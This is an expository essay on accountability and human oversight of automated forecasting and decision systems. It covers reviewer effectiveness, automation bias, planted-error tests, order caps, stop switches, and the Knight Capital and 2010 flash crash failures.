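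All seven answer to a board committee that can question them and impose consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The last column matters most because an owner who has to ask permission to fix a problem may be blamed for someone else's delay. One person can own several parts, but whoever sets the threshold should not also review it.

The insurer can test the table by inventing failures and asking who would answer for each.

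If a hospital group changes how it records walking ability and the forecasts become far too low, the head of patient records is responsible for accepting the changed data without checking it. If the faulty forecasts continue for three months, the head of forecasting must also explain why nobody compared them with actual recoveries. Two people can share responsibility for the failure here because each is responsible for a different mistake.

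Suppose an insurer stops paying for the stay of a patient on intravenous antibiotics, although the case manager asked for more time. The physician who signed the decision has to explain why, and she says that she had four minutes for the case and that the finance department gives her a bonus for keeping stays short. The table has no owner for workloads or bonuses, so the committee could not hold anyone responsible for either. The insurer needs to add a row for staff targets, perhaps under the chief operating officer. In the nH Predict documents, the most damaging number was in a performance plan, so inspecting the model alone would have missed it.

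*A faulty update causes 900 denials on a Friday evening.* The duty manager sees the alarm at 6 p.m. but waits until Monday because she thinks only the chief medical officer can halt denials. The table gives the duty manager the power to halt them herself, so she is accountable for the delay. If nobody had told her about this power, the person who trained her is accountable too. Even if an outside contractor wrote the update, the head of forecasting has to explain why the insurer installed it untested. The insurer can seek compensation from the contractor under their agreement.

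The table may lead a named owner to protect herself by demanding sign-offs that slow every decision, and it may lead unlisted staff to assume that problems are someone else's job. Failures also arise from the way the parts combine. In the second example, the forecast, the threshold and the physician's decision could each look reasonable alone. The committee should therefore question the owners together after a serious failure. It should also update the table whenever a named owner leaves.

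Small organisations may have only two people for seven rows. They can still name both, and ask an outsider to do the review.

### A law that names individuals

Britain requires financial firms to do something similar under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and for most other financial firms in December 2019. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards had concluded that senior bankers avoided personal responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

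Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are easier to spot. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they have to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version of this rule would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped it. Under a companion scheme, firms must certify each year that certain other staff, including those who approve or monitor trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

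A manager who delegates software work to a supplier can still be held responsible when it fails, as happened at TSB. In April 2018, the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier running the new system was ready.

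Abarca had real authority over the project, unlike the operators Elish describes. But his fine came five years after the failure and was a tiny fraction of the bank's. It may have led other executives to question their suppliers, but it didn't help the customers who were locked out in 2018.

Evidence that the regime improves behaviour is limited. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of those surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Respondents worked for firms that the PRA supervises, so they had reason to answer favourably, and opinions about behaviour are weaker evidence than a fall in failures would be. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that managers now take more care or that regulators find it hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been. Firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in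 2025 the government proposed simplifying the regime.

The staggered start allows a better test, because researchers could compare misconduct at banks, which joined in 2016, with misconduct at firms that joined in 2019, both before 2016 and while only the banks were covered. The comparison would be imperfect because banks were also adapting to other reforms after the financial crisis, and misconduct often takes years to come to light.

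## Making human review effective

The physician in the insurer's ownership table can continue a patient's payments without asking anyone. To do so when the forecast is wrong, she needs time to examine the case and the competence to judge how an 85-year-old's shoulder heals. She also needs information that doesn't come from the software, for example from a call to the nursing home, because a file containing only the forecast and its inputs will usually seem to support the forecast. Finally, she needs the authority to reject the forecast, and she must not lose pay or standing for using it.

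If any one of these is missing, the review can become a formality. Cigna's doctors reportedly took too little time, Ofqual's advisers had no authority, and naviHealth's case managers say they faced penalties. Rules often don't specify these conditions. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on accountability call for human oversight without stating who should review, what evidence they should use, or what authority they should have to overrule.

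### When people improve a forecast

Companies have let staff change software's forecasts for decades. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with what happened at four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same research, describes them as a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Planners could raise or lower each forecast the software produced. On average they changed 75% of the forecasts, and at the food company 91%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

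At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped most, probably because planners risked them only when they had solid information, such as a coming promotion that was missing from the software's data. Small changes made little difference and sometimes made the forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that planners made some of them just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tended to adjust the forecasts presented early and accept the later ones unchanged.

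Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when software forecasts sales of 600, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. If the planners had made only their downward changes, accuracy would have improved by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Because promotions do raise sales, a company can't ban upward changes, but it can require planners to record a reason for each one. In a separate survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, yet none of the four companies in the study did so effectively.

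The retailer's results looked much worse, with planners' upward changes raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any likely demand, rather than expected sales. In the kettle shop, expected sales are 120, while the stock needed is 186. An institution can't tell whether a reviewer improves a forecast unless the reviewer is estimating the same quantity as the forecast.

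Language models can now make these changes too. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent revises the software's forecast through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. But automated adjusters can repeat the planners' mistakes. *JudgeCast* (2026) reports that its system's failures on electricity data included moving some forecasts in the wrong direction and changing others that were already nearly right.

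### Staff who saw the wrong score

Planners mostly add information to a forecast that works as intended. A fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experienced staff respond when the forecast is wrong.

The hotline's staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data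 covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The tool influenced the staff's decisions. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have scored 18 or more for removal, and this rose to 71% afterward. But they did not rely on the score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the reports that had been scored too low and 15% of the others.

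Staff did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Some families may therefore have been investigated because of a database fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff had heard the caller and had time to look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool read them as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may not have noticed any errors in the scores, and may just have given more weight to what the caller told them. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The researchers could not vary these conditions separately, and they ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

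### When people defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested for related problems among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants made predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about borrowers, with help from a risk forecast presented in several ways. Some presentations improved the predictions, but none enabled participants to judge accuracy well.

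Experiments on the general public may exaggerate how often professionals defer to automated forecasts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that did not report the bias all used specialists on tasks that fitted their jobs. People doing small tasks for pay have little reason to check a forecast about a stranger, though a professional whose employer rewards speed may behave more like them.

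The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they thought well of AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but made its effects worse, because participants moved closer to the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer's own estimate is 40 and the AI wrongly suggests 80. She might settle on 50 with plenty of time and on 60 in a hurry. The researchers caution that the finding on frequency may reflect how they simulated time pressure.

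Automated recommendations can also change reviewers' standards without making reviewers less accurate overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw no recommendation required fairly strong evidence before answering yes. Those who saw a recommendation accepted weaker evidence, and their standard kept changing as they used the system. Experts told cases apart better than novices, but their standards shifted just as much. In a benefits office, a shift like this could lead reviewers to catch more fraud but cut off more honest families, with the same total number of mistakes.

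AI advice can still be useful. Xu and colleagues cite a preregistered study in which a language model's help made human forecasters more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the model to be overconfident. The study did not establish why. Even if good advice raises a reviewer's average accuracy, she may still miss most of the cases in which the advice is wrong.

### When the software is the better forecaster

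If the software forecasts better than the reviewer, the reviewer's changes may make its forecasts worse. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper led from the University of Michigan, asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Both groups used the same summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

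Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best of three investors with MBA training scored 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. Given any two projects, the model picked the more successful one 79% of the time, and the best investor did so 67% of the time. Combining the model's ranking with that investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than the model alone. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who has the final check on a better forecast adds only noise.

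The researchers combined the rankings afterwards, so nobody in the study reviewed a forecast. A reviewer might change only the few forecasts she knew something about, and the researchers acknowledge that people and models working together might do better. Their design also removed the independent information that seems to have helped the hotline staff in Allegheny County. Thirty projects is a small sample, and the model's lead over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. The managers also did better on a different measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices.

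Averaging in a weaker forecaster's number can improve a forecast if the two forecasters' errors are different enough. Suppose the kettle software's sales forecasts typically miss by 10 kettles and a buyer's by 15, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average typically misses by √(10² + 15²)/2, or about 9 kettles, which is better than the software alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by √(10² + 15² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 15)/2, or about 11, which is worse. A buyer can therefore improve the software's forecast by using separate information, such as news that a rival shop is closing, but probably not by studying the same sales chart the software uses.

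Buyers may lose this independence if they all consult a chatbot before deciding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult one source that seems authoritative.

Even if larger studies confirm that the best model should rank projects alone, people still have to choose what it predicts. The Michigan researchers chose the money raised. A public fund might care more about jobs in poor regions, and a fundraising forecast cannot determine how much more. Someone also has to explain the fund's choice to rejected founders and provide a remedy if a forecast was based on a false record. People can do all of this without adjusting individual rankings. Csaszar and colleagues expect people to contribute most before and after the forecast, by framing the question, gathering information and acting on the answer.

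### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

The promise of human review may make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably correct algorithms, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The promise of review reassures the public, so agencies use systems they should have fixed or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency's leaders can blame the reviewer.

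One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a forecast of reoffending when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the forecast. Green points out that a forecast is useful only if it changes some sentences, but changing sentences brings back the court's original worry.

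Green illustrates the problem of blame with a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system should be held accountable for it.

He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that its planned human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

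Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that even good reviewers come too late. He imagines a city whose software coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The software directs investment towards neighbourhoods that already perform well and sends more police to areas with more recorded crime, where the police then record even more. Each decision follows from the goals the city set, so a person reviewing the decisions one by one finds nothing to correct. Santoro calls reliance on such reviews the "oversight fallacy". He wants officials to decide in advance what the software may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and what should trigger a review or shutdown.

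The Allegheny County study is a partial answer to both. County staff made up for many errors in a real system, under conditions that an agency can copy. Santoro cites the county's tool as an example of delegated authority, but the staff who used it were still useful. The tool's fault appeared during use, so approval before launch would not have caught it.

But the hotline staff could correct only individual cases, not the county's decision to predict removals and repeat reports or its choice of 18 as the cut-off. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data, from political ones, such as giving too little weight to fairness. Someone reviewing individual cases can catch some administrative errors but has little chance of catching political ones, which appear in the totals for whole neighbourhoods. His example is an invented city, so it shows how this failure could happen, not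 how often it does. His remedy also includes thresholds that send cases to a person, who needs to be able to review them well.

Green concedes that better methods could improve human review, but argues that even perfect reviewers would lend respectability to a system that violates people's rights. That is a good reason to reject such a system, but a weak objection to reviewing kettle orders or an insurer's length-of-stay forecasts, where the usual complaint is that the forecast is wrong. In such cases, an institution can meet much of Green's demand for evidence by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

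### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to forecast fraud, and its reviewers check 1,000 cases before any payment stops. Managers have planted errors in 50 of them, using altered copies of closed cases so that no family can lose money. The reviewers override 80 forecasts, including 15 of the 50 with planted errors.

The reviewers caught 15 of the 50 planted errors, or 30%. With a sample this small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the reviewers are also missing about 70% of the real errors. Suppose a later check confirms that 12 of the other 65 overrides corrected genuine mistakes. If those 12 were 30% of the total, the cases contained about 40 genuine mistakes and the reviewers missed about 28.

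The override rate of 8% reveals none of this, as a comparison with two other imaginary teams shows.

| Team | All forecasts overridden | Planted errors caught | Other forecasts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's reviewers | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 65 of 950 (7%) |
| A more skilled team | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 950 (4%) |
| A team that picks cases at random | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |

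The skilled team has the same override rate as the agency's reviewers but misses only five planted errors. The random team has no skill but catches as many planted errors as the agency's reviewers, while overriding 285 other forecasts, most of them probably correct. The agency therefore needs to know both how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct forecasts they reject.

Reviewers may agree with software often only because it is usually right, as with the Durham police tool, but some of the guidance Green examined treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If the agency responded by setting a quota for overrides, its reviewers could meet it with pointless changes, much like the planners' small adjustments.

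The test's value depends on which errors are planted. Obvious ones, such as a claimant aged 212, make reviewers look better than they are. Copying past faults, such as Allegheny County's false zeros, is fairer. Even then, the test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that managers thought of.

Staff should know that the agency plants errors but not which cases contain them. If managers punish reviewers for missing a planted error, reviewers may protect themselves by overriding anything doubtful. The agency must also remove the planted cases before its software acts on or learns from them.

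The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test. An agency could not ethically repeat it with live reports, because a false low score could leave a child in danger.

### Other ways to design a review

A reviewer can write down her own estimate before she sees the forecast, and Green cites research suggesting that this improves decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, participants identified aircraft before and after receiving advice, some of it wrong. An insurer that recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw a forecast could also count how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The method takes time, though, and a hurried physician may type any number just to move on.

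Random audits can find mistakes that nobody thought to include in a test with planted errors. A second expert decides a random sample of cases without seeing the forecast or the first decision. When errors are rare, audits are a slow way to measure the share that reviewers catch. If 4% of forecasts are wrong, the auditor has to examine about 1,250 cases to find 50 errors. The auditor may also have to wait for the outcome to tell which forecasts were wrong, and some outcomes never become known because the institution acted on the forecast.

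Having a second reader check every case doubles the review work. If each reader independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. But if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Two physicians should be less likely to miss the same errors if one examines the patient and the other reads the medical notes than if both read the same file.

An AI can provide a cheap second review, but it may repeat the first system's mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. Xu and colleagues report that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups made up of copies of one model.

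Institutions often ask reviewers to justify overrides but not agreements. Allegheny County's staff needed approval to drop a high-scoring case, but not to investigate it. Such a rule can prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the easiest choice. The labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra work discourages people from correcting a machine. Institutions could reduce this imbalance by requiring a short written reason for a random share of agreements, and by auditing agreements as well as overrides.

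It should then tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. Fildes and Goodwin recommend studying large errors, without blame, to improve future forecasts. A buyer might learn that her downward changes usually help and that half of her upward changes are in the wrong direction.

A few planted errors and a small monthly audit are probably enough for kettle orders. Wrongly stopping a family's benefit does far more harm, so an agency could reasonably require the reviewer's own estimate and a second reader with different evidence before it cuts off payments. If reviewers still catch only 30% of planted errors after the agency has given them more time and better information, it should not rely on them to make the software safe. It should improve the forecasts or stop using them to cut off payments.

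## Limits, halts and stop switches

Even reviewers who catch every planted error can't keep up with software that sends 50 wrong orders a minute. For that kind of fault, an institution needs controls that work as fast as the software.

### How much a fault can cost

The institution can estimate its exposure to a fault as

actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until the halt takes effect.

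Suppose a faulty update makes the kettle chain's software send 50 wrong orders a minute. Each order loses $200, and the chain takes 20 minutes to stop the software. The chain loses 50 × $200 × 20 = $200,000. If the software had to stop after every 100 orders until a person approved more, it would stop after two minutes, and the chain would lose $20,000.

Other limits work equally well over 20 minutes but much worse if the fault starts at 9 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday.

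| Control | Loss after 20 minutes | Loss after the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Rate limit of 5 orders a minute | $20,000 | $3.6 million |
| Cap of 100 orders an hour, which resets by itself | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Cap of 100 orders without fresh approval | $20,000 | $20,000 |

A rate limit gives people more time to intervene, which helps only if somebody is watching. The cap in the last row works even if nobody notices the fault. But if the software reaches that cap on a Friday night because of a real cold spell, it will order no more heaters until someone approves them.

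A cap can be too low or too high. If the chain normally sends 1,000 orders a day, a cap of 100 means ten approvals a day, and the person giving them may soon approve them without checking. A cap of 2,000 would rarely interrupt anyone but would let a fault cost $400,000.

Counting orders also wouldn't catch a single order for 46,000 kettles instead of 46. The chain could limit the size of each order, but a thousand wrong orders for 46 kettles would still get through. A limit on the total value of orders since the last approval covers both cases.

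### Automatic halts and the stop switch

An automatic halt stops the pipeline when some value leaves its normal range. A retail chain's ordering software, for example, could halt if the sales records arrive empty, if a forecast is three times the product's highest past sales, or if the day's orders far exceed the usual number.

Every such check will sometimes stop software that is working properly. Suppose daily orders follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A halt set at 1,300 orders would be triggered by chance about once every two years. If the chain watched 100 independent measures this way, it would have a false alarm about once a week, and more often in practice because real sales have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. Staff who restart the software after a false alarm every week will probably also restart it after a real one. The chain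 should therefore reserve automatic halts for a few measures closely tied to the harm, such as the total value of orders, and use the others only to alert staff.

A person with a stop switch can deal with faults that the automated checks don't cover. Whenever the pipeline runs, someone must have the authority to stop it without asking permission, like the duty operations manager in the insurer's ownership table. If stopping kettle orders for an hour costs $500 in late deliveries, and leaving a fault running for that hour costs 50 × $200 × 60 = $600,000, the cost-loss rule suggests she should stop the software whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.1%. She should therefore stop it first and investigate afterwards, and managers shouldn't penalise her for false alarms.

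The stop switch should block orders at the last point before they leave the company. If it only stops new forecasts, thousands of orders already waiting may still go out. It should also work when the ordering software has frozen. Before restarting, staff should discard the waiting orders and calculate new ones, because the old ones are based on out-of-date stock figures.

The chain can test the switch with a timed drill, which also gives it a realistic halt time to use as the last term in the exposure formula. Managers who assume a halt takes two minutes may find that it takes twenty because the switch holder's password has expired.

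### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failures of these controls come from financial markets. They involve automated trading in general, and neither of the programs at the centre of the two cases below made forecasts. The cases are still useful because a forecasting pipeline's orders can go wrong in the same ways.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

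The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once it had filled the original. Knight stopped using one of the software's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

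When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers worked correctly, but the reused setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. From 212 customer orders, Power Peg produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 other stocks than it owned. In the exposure formula, this is about 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of $115 per trade, for 45 minutes.

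Knight could have caught the fault before trading began. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the holdings grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, which was too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic block.

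Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the software kept trading, but Knight should have stopped the orders first. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well. Going back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update, but it is safe only if the old version still works with everything that has changed since.

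Knight had released the code in stages, adding servers over several days from 27 July. But the exchange programme it was written for did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages apparently handled no relevant live orders. In a useful staged release, the new version does real work on a small scale. For example, the kettle chain could let a new version place orders for one branch for a week, under a low cap, before extending it to ten branches and then to all of them. This delays improvements, and a week in May won't reveal a fault that appears only at Christmas. Running two versions side by side also adds risk, as the eighth server showed.

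The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, and required an independent consultant to review its controls. It also criticised Knight's narrow response to earlier incidents. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

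### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Unlike Knight's software, which malfunctioned, the main programs involved seem to have worked as designed. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

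Prices were already falling that day because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual orders and programs that factored in price and time.

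High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200, according to the official report. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few other buyers had appeared.

The 9% target was a kind of rate limit, but unlike a limit fixed in advance, it allowed faster selling as trading volume rose. The kettle chain would make the same mistake if it capped each product's orders at 9% of the day's total, because a fault that inflated the total would also raise the cap.

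At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms' own systems had paused when prices fell sharply, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would cancel their trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms then withdrew from the market, while others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000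 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

The exchange's pause had stopped everyone at once and let orders collect, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Each firm had a sensible reason to pause, but together the pauses made the market worse for anyone who had to sell.

#### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the importance of the large sale. It said the fund company made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but official figures support its second claim: the fund company had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The fund company could still have helped start the fall without making most of the sales in it.

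Kirilenko and colleagues studied every trading account in the E-mini market and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These firms and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each program separately would therefore probably not have revealed the danger.

In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", placing large orders that he meant to cancel. In a draft paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the market's orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They considered the official explanation consistent with the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but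 the plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

Another explanation is that arbitrage between exchanges broke down. Arbitrage traders keep a share's price equal across exchanges by buying it where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call suggestive evidence for this explanation in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash.

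It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large share fund were increasingly delayed from about the time the crash began. Shortly after the pause, delayed trades began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began just after that. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery, but not sufficient.

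The pause was still a reasonable risk, because stopping trading for five seconds does very little harm. Members of the regulators' advisory committee thought it had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Rules for trading firms and exchanges

Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the overall market did not fall far enough during the flash crash to trigger any of the existing market-wide halts. In June 2010, the SEC (2010) approved a trial of trading pauses for individual shares. Price bands later replaced these pauses. The main American and European rules now place duties on both trading firms and exchanges.

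| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong or duplicated; review the controls every year and have the chief executive certify them |
| US price bands | Exchanges and other trading venues | Prevent trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies; pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
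| US market-wide halts | Exchanges | Pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%; close for the day at 20% |
| EU algorithmic trading rules for firms | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Limit the price, size and number of orders; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it; be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once |
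| EU algorithmic trading rules for exchanges | Exchanges and other trading venues | Be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply |

These duties apply whether or not a forecast triggered the order. The EU limit on repeated executions is much like the kettle chain's cap of 100 orders without new approval.

A rule that requires controls does not guarantee that firms will have them. The market access rule had applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply.

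The exposure formula is a better starting point for finding missing controls than an inventory, which lists only the controls that exist. At each point where actions leave the institution, someone should ask what limits the number of actions, what limits the loss from each, and what would stop them.

### When a halt does harm

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply at the opening, after a plunge in China. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times that day. Most pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. Some held off because they could not trade paused shares or feared being unable to sell a fund if it was paused. Some funds briefly sold for over 20% below the value of their holdings.

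The fall triggered the pauses, which probably made it harder for prices to recover. Exchanges later changed how trading reopens after a pause.

People who expect a halt may also rush to act before it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if a major index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. After the pause, a further fall of two percentage points would lock out anyone who still wanted to sell, which gave investors a reason to sell quickly. The market closed early on the rule's first day, 4 January. On 7 January, it closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down, so it is hard to say how much the rule added to the fall.

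The United States had a better experience with market-wide halts in March 2020, when they took effect on four days as the pandemic spread. An industry working group, whose members included the exchanges that ran the halts, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The wider gap between the American thresholds, 7% and 13%, may also have given investors less reason to rush.

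A similar rush could happen in a hospital. If its software stopped approving patient transfers after 20 a day, wards might send in requests early, including some for patients who could wait. Keeping a separate manual route for urgent patients would reduce the incentive.

### Stopping a service that people depend on

An exchange can halt trading in a share for five seconds without harming many people, and it can sometimes cancel bad trades afterwards. A hospital that stops its software may leave patients without care, and it can't undo the result. Like an exchange, the hospital can still use hard limits that trigger an automatic block, alerts to someone on duty and a stop switch controlled by a named person. But it also needs a safe way to care for patients while the software is off.

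| What the software does | Harm from stopping it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts nurses to patients who may deteriorate | Nurses notice some patients too late | Nurses check every patient on a schedule |
| Stops benefit payments when it forecasts fraud | Some fraudulent payments continue | The agency keeps paying while staff review cases |
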